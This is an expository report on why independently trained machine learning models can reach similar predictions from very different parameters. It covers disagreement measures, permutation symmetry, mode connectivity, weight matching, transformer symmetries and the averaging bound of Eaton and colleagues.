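# Why separately trained models can make similar predictions from very different parameters

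## Parameters, predictions and how to measure disagreement

A machine learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into a prediction. Engineers choose the function's general form, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a computer adjusts these until the function fits a collection of examples. Running the same procedure twice usually produces two very different lists of parameters. The two resulting functions still often give nearly the same predictions, at least on average, and the reason is not obvious.

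### Models, losses and training runs

The simplest case is a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, whose parameters are the slope a and the intercept b. A neural network is also a function with parameters, but it has far more of them. It consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, t), called ReLU. The weights and constants are the parameters. A decision tree instead passes an input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions ("is the blood pressure above 140?") to an endpoint, or leaf, and outputs the value stored there. Its parameters are the variable and threshold in each question and the leaf values.

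A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a numeric target y, the usual loss is the squared error, (y − f(x))². For a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Training is a search for parameters with a low average loss on the training examples. For networks, this search nearly always uses a version of stochastic gradient descent, which starts from small random weights. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples, finds the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a little that way. A training run is one execution of this procedure, from random start to finished model.

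Training has several sources of randomness. A number called the seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the batches and any random cropping or flipping of images. The training sample is drawn from a wider population. Graphics processors also add randomness, because they do not always do arithmetic in the same order, which changes the rounding errors.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, separated some of these sources by training a standard image network five times per setting on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With nothing held fixed, two runs on an ordinary processor named different classes for about 8.0% of test images. Using the same starting weights lowered this to 5.7%, while using only the same batch order barely changed it (7.9%). Fixing both lowered it to zero. On a graphics processor,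 even with everything under the experimenters' control held fixed, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished models disagreed on 3.7% of images. Accuracy stayed close to 91.7% throughout. Hardware differences alone can therefore lead a run to different parameters, so it is unrealistic to expect identical ones.

### Convex and non-convex problems

In some problems this would hardly matter. Think of a model as a point in parameter space, the space whose coordinates are its weights, and of the training loss L as a landscape over that space. The loss is convex if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

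L(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λL(u) + (1−λ)L(v).

A loss function is convex if, everywhere on the straight segment between any two models' parameters, the loss is no higher than the matching weighted average of the losses at the ends. A bowl-shaped loss is convex, while a loss with two valleys and a ridge between them is non-convex.

Even when the loss is convex, solutions can be far apart, because the loss can have the same minimum value across a whole region of parameters. Suppose a linear model predicts weight from height, given in both centimetres and inches. A coefficient of 1 on centimetres and 0 on inches gives the same function as 0 on centimetres and 2.54 on inches, as do infinitely many other combinations.

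A strongly convex function cannot have a flat bottom. It must satisfy the inequality above even when (μ/2)λ(1−λ)‖u − v‖² is subtracted from the right-hand side, for some fixed μ > 0, where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two points. *Strong Convexity in Stochastic Programs with Deviation Risk Measures* (2018) explains that a convex function has a flat plane supporting it from below at each point, while a strongly convex function has an upward-curving bowl.

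Now suppose that two runs both reach a loss within ε of the lowest possible value, L*. Setting λ = ½ gives

L(midpoint) ≤ L* + ε − (μ/8)‖u − v‖².

The midpoint cannot have a loss below L*, so ‖u − v‖² ≤ 8ε/μ. With μ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the two sets of parameters are at most 0.2 apart, and this distance shrinks to zero as ε does. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the standard theorem that the minimiser is unique, along with the matching bound on how fast the loss must rise around it. Two runs that both optimise a strongly convex loss well on the same training set therefore have nearly the same parameters.

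Even a very small neural network can have a non-convex loss. One example is f(x) = w₂w₁x, which has no nonlinear activation. If it is trained to reproduce y = x on inputs whose average square is 1, its mean squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is zero at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is non-convex. It is also zero at (2, ½) and (100, 0.01), and all four zero-loss settings compute the same function, f(x) = x. Larger networks have other ways to change the parameters without changing the function, such as reordering their hidden units.

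Separately trained networks can end up with different parameters even if none of them gets stuck at a poor local minimum. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* proves, under a simplifying independence assumption, that the expected loss of a deep network is non-convex but that every local minimum is a global minimum. Even then, the loss does not favor any one of the many parameter settings that minimize it.

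Drawing a line segment between two models makes little sense for decision trees, because nothing lies halfway between a first question about age and a first question about income. Breiman (2001) found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a tree quite different from the original with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

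### Close in one space, distant in another

Models can also be compared in prediction space, where each model is treated as the function it computes. Two models are close in this space if their outputs are similar on typical inputs, whatever their weights. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) state in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that networks or trees with nearly minimal loss can be very far apart in parameter space, or impossible to compare there because their architectures differ, yet under suitable conditions they must be close in prediction space.

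The population error of a model is its expected loss on fresh data from the distribution that produced the training sample. With squared loss it is E[(y − f(x))²], where E is the average over that distribution. Training loss can be much lower if the model has memorised its examples. R(F) is the lowest population error that any model in a class F can approach, where F might be all networks with at most n internal units. A near-minimiser is a model in F whose population error is at most R(F) + ε for some small ε. If the best network of a given size has an error of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, every network of that size with an error up to 0.21 is a near-minimiser. R(F) can be large, so a near-minimiser may not predict well.

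### Three measures of disagreement

Eaton and colleagues measure the distance between two functions by their expected squared difference,

D(f₁, f₂) = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²],

which suits theory because it has an exact algebraic link to the errors of the two models and of their average. For classifiers the commonest measure is the label disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two models' top classes differ. It ignores how confident either model was. The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole probability distributions. If one model gives class c the probability p_c and the other gives it q_c, the divergence on that input is the sum over classes of p_c · log(p_c/q_c), and one then averages over inputs. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, and it grows very large when the second model all but excludes something that the first considers possible.

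Here are four invented spam filters and the probability that each assigns to "spam" for four emails. A filter labels an email spam if the probability exceeds one half.

| Email | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| b | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

Compare models 1 and 2 first. They differ by 0.04 on emails a and b and not at all on the others, so D = (0.0016 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.0008. Both differences cross the one-half line, which makes the label disagreement rate 2 out of 4, or 50%. The KL divergence on email a is 0.52·ln(0.52/0.48) + 0.48·ln(0.48/0.52) ≈ 0.0032. It is the same on b and zero on c and d, and the average is 0.0016. The same arithmetic for the other two filters gives:

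| Pair | D | Label disagreement | KL (model 1 first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0008 | 50% | 0.0016 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.0225 | 0% | 0.057 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.0099 | 0% | 0.220 |

The most divergent pair is different under each measure. Models 1 and 2 compute almost the same function but give opposite labels to half the emails. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, describes this effect. Near a decision boundary, a minimal change in the scores flips the label, whereas elsewhere only a large change does. KL also depends on the order of the models. With model 1 second, the figure for models 1 and 4 drops to 0.054 and the figure for models 1 and 3 rises to 0.078, which reverses their ranking. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, doesn't depend on the order.

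Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the models' full probabilities, after rescaling each model's largest to 1. In the CIFAR-10 runs with nothing held fixed, disagreement on this measure was 9.2%, against 8.0% for labels. The probabilities therefore differed substantially too, which suggests that the label disagreement did not come mostly from near-ties. Label disagreement can also miss differences between models. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, found small image classifiers with similar accuracy and similar label disagreement whose confidence scores followed visibly different distributions.

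Low error guarantees some agreement. If two classifiers give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It can still vary widely below that limit. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They may disagree on as little as 1% of inputs, if the second differs only by correcting some of the first one's mistakes, or on as much as 19%, if they never err on the same input.

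*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) constructs a case in which disagreement reaches the ceiling. Its 100 data points sit in equal groups at the four corners of a square, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. No straight line separates the labels. The best linear classifiers reach 75% accuracy, and there are four of them, each of which gets a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points. Being near-minimisers therefore does not guarantee that models agree, at least on labels, so explaining why networks and trees agree requires something more.

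### Disagreement as variance

Because a training run involves chance, one can treat it as drawing a function at random, which is how Banerjee and colleagues set up their tests. Fix an input x. The prediction f(x) then varies from run to run with some variance. For two independent runs the average predictions cancel and the cross term vanishes, which leaves

E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²] = 2 Var(f(x)).

Eaton and colleagues note that the expected D between two independent runs is twice the variance of the training procedure, averaged over inputs. For example, if each run outputs 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the variance is 0.01. Two runs match half the time and differ by 0.2 otherwise, so their expected squared difference is 0.02.

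What this variance includes depends on what changes between runs. Redrawing only the seed leaves out variation from the training sample, whereas the basic setting of Eaton and colleagues gives each run a fresh sample. A small D does not show that a procedure predicts well, because one that ignores its data and always outputs 0.5 has a D of zero.

### Names for the problem

Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" is the best-known name for the existence of many different models in a class with about the same minimum error. It comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. In linear regression, choosing the best five of 30 variables means comparing about 140,000 subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error but point to different variables as important. Breiman was concerned more with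 explanation than prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the effect as the impossibility of determining which model generated the data.

Engineers who regularly retrain deployed systems also encounter disagreement between models. In 2016, Cormier and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the word "churn" for what this report calls the label disagreement rate. They wanted to reduce unnecessary churn, the changes in predictions that fix some errors but introduce as many new ones.

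Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where competing models with nearly equal error give conflicting predictions. They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change after a switch to any single competing model. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and the predictions for 44% depended on the choice of model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures from labels to estimated risks, counting a conflict when two estimates differ by at least a chosen amount. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues,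 2025) lists underspecification and instability as other names for much the same thing.

The terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Marx and colleagues draw two classifiers that make the same prediction on every training point but differ in which variable matters, which is the Rashomon effect without predictive multiplicity. The same is true of networks with distant weights and similar outputs. Ambiguity and discrepancy measure the worst case over all competing models, including ones that no ordinary training run would find, whereas the expected D measures how much two runs typically disagree. A problem can therefore have high ambiguity and a low expected D.

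## How distant parameters can compute the same function

The simplest way for two networks to have distant weights and identical outputs is for one to be a reordered copy of the other. Each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) has its own incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights. Permutation symmetry means that swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all of these values, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order.

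In matrix form, a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ applies the nonlinear function to each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix V. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ. Since σ treats every unit alike, and Pᵀ undoes P,

VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b).

A layer of n units has n! orderings, which for 100 units is about 9.3 × 10^157. A network's total is the product of its layers' counts. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a total of 10^3,498 for a network with three layers of 512 units and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

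Training does not favour any of these orderings. The starting weights are usually drawn at random from the same distribution for every unit, and gradient descent treats the units alike, so reordering the units at the start only reorders them in the finished network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent runs therefore end up with different orderings.

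ReLU units have a second symmetry. For any c > 0, max(0, ct) = c · max(0, t), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. A unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 computes the same function as one with (300, 400) and 0.02, although the two settings are about 495 apart. This symmetry probably matters less for trained networks. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) sets it aside because gradient descent tends to settle on balanced weights but reaches all orderings of the units equally often.

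Some symmetries are only approximate and depend on the data. Bürgin and colleagues consider a unit with no access to one pixel of an image. If neighbouring pixels nearly determine the missing one, the unit can compute almost the same feature from those instead. The two versions would differ on strange images, but not on the images the network receives. For this reason, removing the exact symmetries from an architecture doesn't always make separate runs assign the same features to the same units.

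### Two networks with opposite weights

A network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and no bias terms is enough to show how comparing weights directly can mislead. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This equals x for every input, because positive x gives x − 0 = x and negative x gives 0 − (−x) = x.

Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped. B's input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 1), so it computes −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is x again. A's full weight vector is (1, −1, 1, −1), and B's is its negative, (−1, 1, −1, 1). Both vectors have length 2, and they are 4 apart, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of that length.

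Averaging the weights gives four zeros, and so a network that outputs 0 for every input, but averaging the predictions gives x. At a fraction t of the way from A to B, each weight is (1 − 2t) times its value in A, so the network outputs (1 − 2t)²x. A ridge in the loss separates two settings that compute the same function, as it did for the network f(x) = w₂w₁x in the previous section.

### Curved paths between solutions

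Straight lines between separately trained networks usually cross a ridge of this kind, but in 2018 two groups independently found paths around it. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random starts. They then held both networks fixed and connected them with a path that had one adjustable point, such as two straight segments that meet at a bend. At each step they measured the loss at a random position on the path and moved the adjustable point to lower it. Draxler and colleagues found similar paths with a method from quantum chemistry.

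The table gives test error in per cent for some of the pairs that Garipov and colleagues joined by a smooth curve. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and data | The two trained networks | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9–7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.6–5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.4–29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
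| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

An error of 90% on ten classes is no better than guessing. The first curve in the table avoids this error and is only 1.55 times as long as the straight line. Such paths are not unique. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) reports multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks.

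*Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a proof by Nguyen that, under mild assumptions, all the parameter settings with a loss below a given level form one connected set. This does not hold for every network. In the earlier example f(x) = w₂w₁x, the zero-loss settings satisfy w₁w₂ = 1, a hyperbola with two separate branches, so no zero-loss path leads from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies larger linear networks with invertible weight matrices, where the zero-loss set also splits into pieces, according to the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two hidden units in a layer flips the sign of the determinant for the matrices on either side of it, so with at least two units per layer, reordering can bring any two zero-loss settings into the same piece.

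Networks along a low-loss path have nearly the same error, but they evidently misclassify different images. Garipov and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of the two networks at the ends of the path had an error of 22.0%, and an ensemble of 50 networks spaced along the path had an error of 21.0%, about the same as an ensemble of three independently trained networks. If every network on the path had made the same predictions as one of the end networks, the extra networks could only have changed the weighting between the two. Pairing one end network with a network 40% of the way along the path already gave an ensemble as good as the two ends together.

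### The straight-line conjecture

Entezari and colleagues made a stronger conjecture in 2021. They measured the ridge between two networks by the loss barrier,

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂)] },

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weight lists and α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line exceeds the matching weighted average of the losses at its ends. If it is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. The conjecture is that, for wide enough networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent would have no barrier between them after a suitable reordering of units. Networks A and B above are an ideal case, since the right reordering makes them identical.

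Entezari and colleagues could not search all the orderings, so much of their evidence is indirect. They compared independently trained networks with randomly reordered copies of a single trained network, for which some reordering is certain to remove the barrier. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two collections had strikingly similar barriers as width, depth and dataset varied, both before and after a limited search for better orderings. This fits the conjecture but is weaker evidence for deep networks. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the barriers before reordering were already nearly as high as guessing would produce, and the search failed to lower them in either collection, even for the copies. The similarity between the collections is therefore little evidence about whether independent runs of these networks learned the same function.

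"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" also proves a version of its conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For two such networks with h hidden units and d input values, some reordering of one network's hidden units lets a network with interpolated weights match the interpolated outputs of the two, up to an error of order h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, d = 784 and the exponent is −1/1,572, so halving this bound would take 2^1,572 times as many hidden units. The theorem shows that the effect is possible in principle, but doesn't explain what happens in networks of practical width.

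### How Git Re-Basin matches units

Ainsworth and colleagues developed a fast weight-matching algorithm that keeps network A fixed and searches for an ordering of network B's units that brings B's weights as close to A's as possible. Reordering the units doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so minimising the distance between the two networks' weight vectors is equivalent to maximising their dot product.

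With one hidden layer, the algorithm scores every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding the products. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score, a standard problem that can be solved exactly and efficiently. In the two-unit example, A's first unit has weights (1, 1) and B's first unit has (−1, −1), so that pair scores −2, while A's first unit and B's second score +2. Keeping B's units in order gives a total of −4 and swapping them gives +4, so the algorithm swaps them, which makes B's weights identical to A's.

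Deeper networks are harder, because reordering one layer changes the order of the weights entering the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orderings for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known or expected. They settle for an approximation:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, hold the neighbouring layers' orderings fixed and find the best pairing for that layer.
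3. Repeat until no layer changes.

No step can lower the total score and there are finitely many orderings, so the procedure stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes. It uses no data, and it may not find the best ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues tried two other methods, one that pairs units with similar activations on training inputs and one that adjusts the ordering to reduce the loss of the averaged network. The loss-based method gave the lowest barriers but needed far more computation.

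All three methods brought the barrier to zero on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Weight matching also gave the first zero barrier between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the barrier fell by 67%.

Width made a large difference to how well matching worked. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes results on CIFAR-10 in which neither VGG-16 nor ResNet-20 appeared to have linear mode connectivity at standard width, even after matching. Matching lowered the barrier enough only once VGG-16 was 4 times as wide and ResNet-20 was 32 times as wide. However, in a theoretical study of two-layer networks, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as width grows, a pattern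 known as double descent.

### Where reordering fails

If a barrier remains between thin networks, it could mean that no good ordering exists or that the algorithm failed to find one. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width because there are so many possible orderings.

Averaging two networks' weights can itself make the resulting network perform poorly. *REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) found that activations in deep networks with averaged weights vary too little from input to input. A single pair of matched units shows why. If their outputs have equal variance and correlation ρ, the average of those outputs has only (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance, or 70% if ρ is 0.4, and the reduction can compound through the layers. Rescaling the units' inputs reduces the problem. A high loss barrier between two networks can therefore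 partly reflect this reduced variance, and doesn't necessarily mean that they learned unrelated features.

Most of the evidence also concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the ordering of network B's units that connects it to A may differ from the one that connects it to C. If all solutions lay in a single valley once their units were reordered, one ordering of each network should work for all partners. There is less evidence for such an ordering, though barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider.

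### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have other symmetries besides reordering. Each head in an attention layer computes scores that set how much every word or image patch draws on the others. These scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by the matching inverse leaves this product unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way, and the heads can be put in any order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that for basic attention these are the only symmetries, apart from exceptional weight settings.

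Many recent language models also use rotary position encoding, which places a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between two words. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose then preserves the attention scores only if the matrix commutes with all these rotations. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of adjustable values in that matrix from 4,096 to 64. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds position information to the input, leaves all 4,096 adjustable. Tran and colleagues found that whether two transformers connect along a straight line after alignment depends heavily on the type of position encoding.

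Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used a further symmetry. Each transformer layer reads from and adds to a shared vector, called the residual stream. A common normalisation step divides this vector by its overall size, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so one can rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. They trained small image transformers and six-layer versions of the language model GPT-2 from different random starts, and measured these loss barriers:

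| Alignment method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods adjust the alignment to lower the merged network's loss while leaving the second network's function unchanged. Rotations removed the barrier for images, where reordering alone had not. The remaining barrier of 0.41 for GPT-2 is substantial. With natural logarithms, it means the merged model at the worst point on the line gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about two-thirds of the probability that the original models give it, on a geometric average. These models are very small by current standards. *On Linear Mode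 Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to networks that send each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and finds straight low-loss paths there too.

Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that linear relationships more general than reordering neurons connect the layers of separately trained networks. Model stitching tests for such relationships directly by joining the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another and training only a simple, often linear, layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak reported in 2021 that well-performing networks of the same architecture could often be stitched with little loss of accuracy, even when their training methods differed. The late layers of one network can therefore use the other's features after a simple transformation, which is evidence that the two networks' internal features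 are related. However, the connecting layer is trained on the task itself, and the stitched network may still get different inputs wrong from either original network.

### Merging networks that disagree

A successful merge does not prove that two networks have learned the same function, as Ito, Yamada and colleagues showed. They made networks very wide and averaged their weights without reordering them. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the averaged network's accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points below that of the original networks, against 7.0 points with weight matching. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the gaps were 2.7 and 5.1 points. The loss barrier also nearly disappeared once they rescaled the merged network's outputs.

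A wider version of the two-unit example explains how this works. Suppose each network has four hidden units, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two, with all other weights set to zero. Averaging now halves every weight without cancelling any. A signal passes through two halved weights on its way to the output, so the merged network computes ¼(f_A + f_B) = x/2, and doubling this restores x. If B computes 3x instead, the merged network gives x, or 2x after doubling, which is the average of the two networks' predictions even though they disagree.

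Something similar happens approximately in very wide trained networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues found that only a small share of the units in a layer were strongly active, and that two networks' active units overlapped less as width grew. Each network's weights also gave outputs near zero when applied to the other's activations. If both effects were exact, a merged network with L layers would, ignoring constants, output 2^(−L)(f_A + f_B), a scaled-down ensemble of the two. With a much weaker penalty on large weights during training, the active units overlapped more and large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

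In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) searched for orderings that reduce interference between two networks, whereas weight matching looks for orderings that align them. By adding the reordered weights, they merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and two networks trained on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. The networks in each pair had learned different tasks, and the merged network's predictions resembled those of an ensemble of the two.

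Even after ordinary matching, two networks can make different predictions. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) introduced the idea that, when a straight low-loss path joins two networks, each layer of the merged network outputs roughly the average of the two original layers' outputs. The merged network's final output is therefore again roughly that of an ensemble, which can have a low loss because its members make different mistakes.

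### What symmetry leaves unexplained

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of 100 units can represent two different functions, f and g, that fit the training data equally well. If all its units are distinct, each function can be computed by about 9.3 × 10^157 parameter settings that differ only in the order of the units. This explains why two runs that both learn f almost always end up far apart in parameter space. It doesn't explain why both runs learn f, because g has just as many orderings. Bürgin and colleagues start from the observation that separate runs often learn essentially the same features in a different order, but permutation symmetry only accounts for the different order.

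Ainsworth and colleagues constructed good solutions that no reordering of hidden units can join by a straight low-loss path. Ordinary training does not produce solutions of this kind. Linear mode connectivity therefore depends on which solutions training finds, and the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

Neither the distance between two networks' weights nor a low loss barrier between them reliably shows how similar their predictions are. That requires comparing the predictions directly, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan did in 2019 when they compared both predictions and weights. The theory of Eaton and colleagues also uses the two models' predictions, which it averages instead of their weights. In the two-unit example, averaging the predictions gives x, while averaging the weights gave zero.

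## The averaging argument: why near-optimal models must agree

Averaging the predictions of two models never gives a squared error above the average of their two errors, and the more their predictions differ, the more averaging helps. If both models are already close to the best possible, averaging can't reduce the error much, so their predictions can't differ much. Eaton and colleagues used this to bound the disagreement between models for several common training methods.

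### The midpoint identity

Let f₁ and f₂ be two models and f̄(x) = ½(f₁(x) + f₂(x)) their midpoint predictor. On a single example with target y, write r₁ = f₁(x) − y and r₂ = f₂(x) − y for the two errors. The target cancels in the difference, so f₁(x) − f₂(x) = r₁ − r₂, and the midpoint predictor's error is ½(r₁ + r₂). Expanding two squares gives

(r₁ − r₂)² = r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂

(r₁ + r₂)² = r₁² + r₂² + 2r₁r₂.

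Adding these lines removes the product r₁r₂:

(r₁ − r₂)² + (r₁ + r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂².

The second term on the left is four times the midpoint predictor's squared error. Moving it to the right and averaging over the distribution gives the midpoint identity,

D(f₁, f₂) = 2(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2·MSE(f̄)),

where MSE is the expected squared error. For example, if the target is 1 and the predictions are 0.9 and 0.5, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25. The midpoint prediction, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The right-hand side is 2(0.01 + 0.25 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is indeed (0.9 − 0.5)².

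The identity holds exactly for any two functions and any distribution, even if the labels are noisy or the models perform badly. Suppose two models each have an error of 0.20 and their averaged predictions have an error of 0.19. Then D = 2(0.20 + 0.20 − 0.38) = 0.04, so their predictions typically differ by √0.04 = 0.2.

The gain from averaging, 0.01 in this example, is the mean of the two models' errors minus the error of the midpoint predictor. D is always four times this gain. The squared errors of two models and their two-member ensemble on the same test set are therefore enough to calculate D on that set, without any individual predictions. Conversely, D can be measured on unlabelled inputs, and a quarter of it is how far averaging would lower the squared error below the two models' mean. The identity doesn't apply to label error rates.

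### The ambiguity decomposition

The midpoint identity is a special case of an older result about ensembles. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered any number of networks whose outputs are averaged with positive weights that sum to one. They defined the ensemble's ambiguity as the weighted average of the squared distances between the members' predictions and the ensemble's prediction, and showed that

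ensemble error = average error of the members − ambiguity.

With two equally weighted members, each prediction is half the distance between them from their midpoint, so the ambiguity is D/4 and the formula becomes the midpoint identity. For N equally weighted members whose average pairwise disagreement is D, the ambiguity is D(N − 1)/(2N). If D is 0.04, the error of a two-member ensemble is 0.01 below its members' average error, and for an ensemble of any size the reduction is less than 0.02.

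Krogh and Vedelsby had the opposite aim to Eaton and colleagues. "We want the networks to disagree!" they wrote, because ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error so long as it doesn't raise the members' errors by as much. In one test, five networks learned a square wave from 200 random examples, with a different 40 held back from each network. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network trained on all 200, but the held-back examples could be used to estimate each member's error. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average of those estimates gave a good estimate of the ensemble's error.

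They also used the formula to choose training examples. An ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the ambiguity on an input is never more than the members' average error there. High ambiguity therefore guarantees a high average error. They repeatedly requested the label of the input with the highest ambiguity among 800 random ones, and this gave a clearly more accurate ensemble than adding examples at random. Low ambiguity doesn't guarantee a low error, because networks can agree on a wrong answer.

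### From the identity to a bound

Eaton and colleagues limit how much averaging could possibly help and so limit D. Suppose a class of models H contains the midpoint predictor. Its error is then at least R(H), the lowest error any model in H can approach. Replacing MSE(f̄) with R(H) in the identity gives

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 2(MSE(f₁) − R(H)) + 2(MSE(f₂) − R(H)).

If both models have errors within ε of R(H), then D ≤ 4ε. Suppose the best error in the class is 0.20 and two models both have an error of 0.21. If D were 0.08, their average would have an error of 0.21 − 0.02 = 0.19. This is impossible because the average is also in the class, so its error can't be below 0.20. D can therefore be at most 0.04. The typical difference is the square root of D, so it shrinks more slowly than ε. In this example it could be as large as 0.2. To guarantee that it is at most 0.02, both models would have to be within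 0.0001 of the best error.

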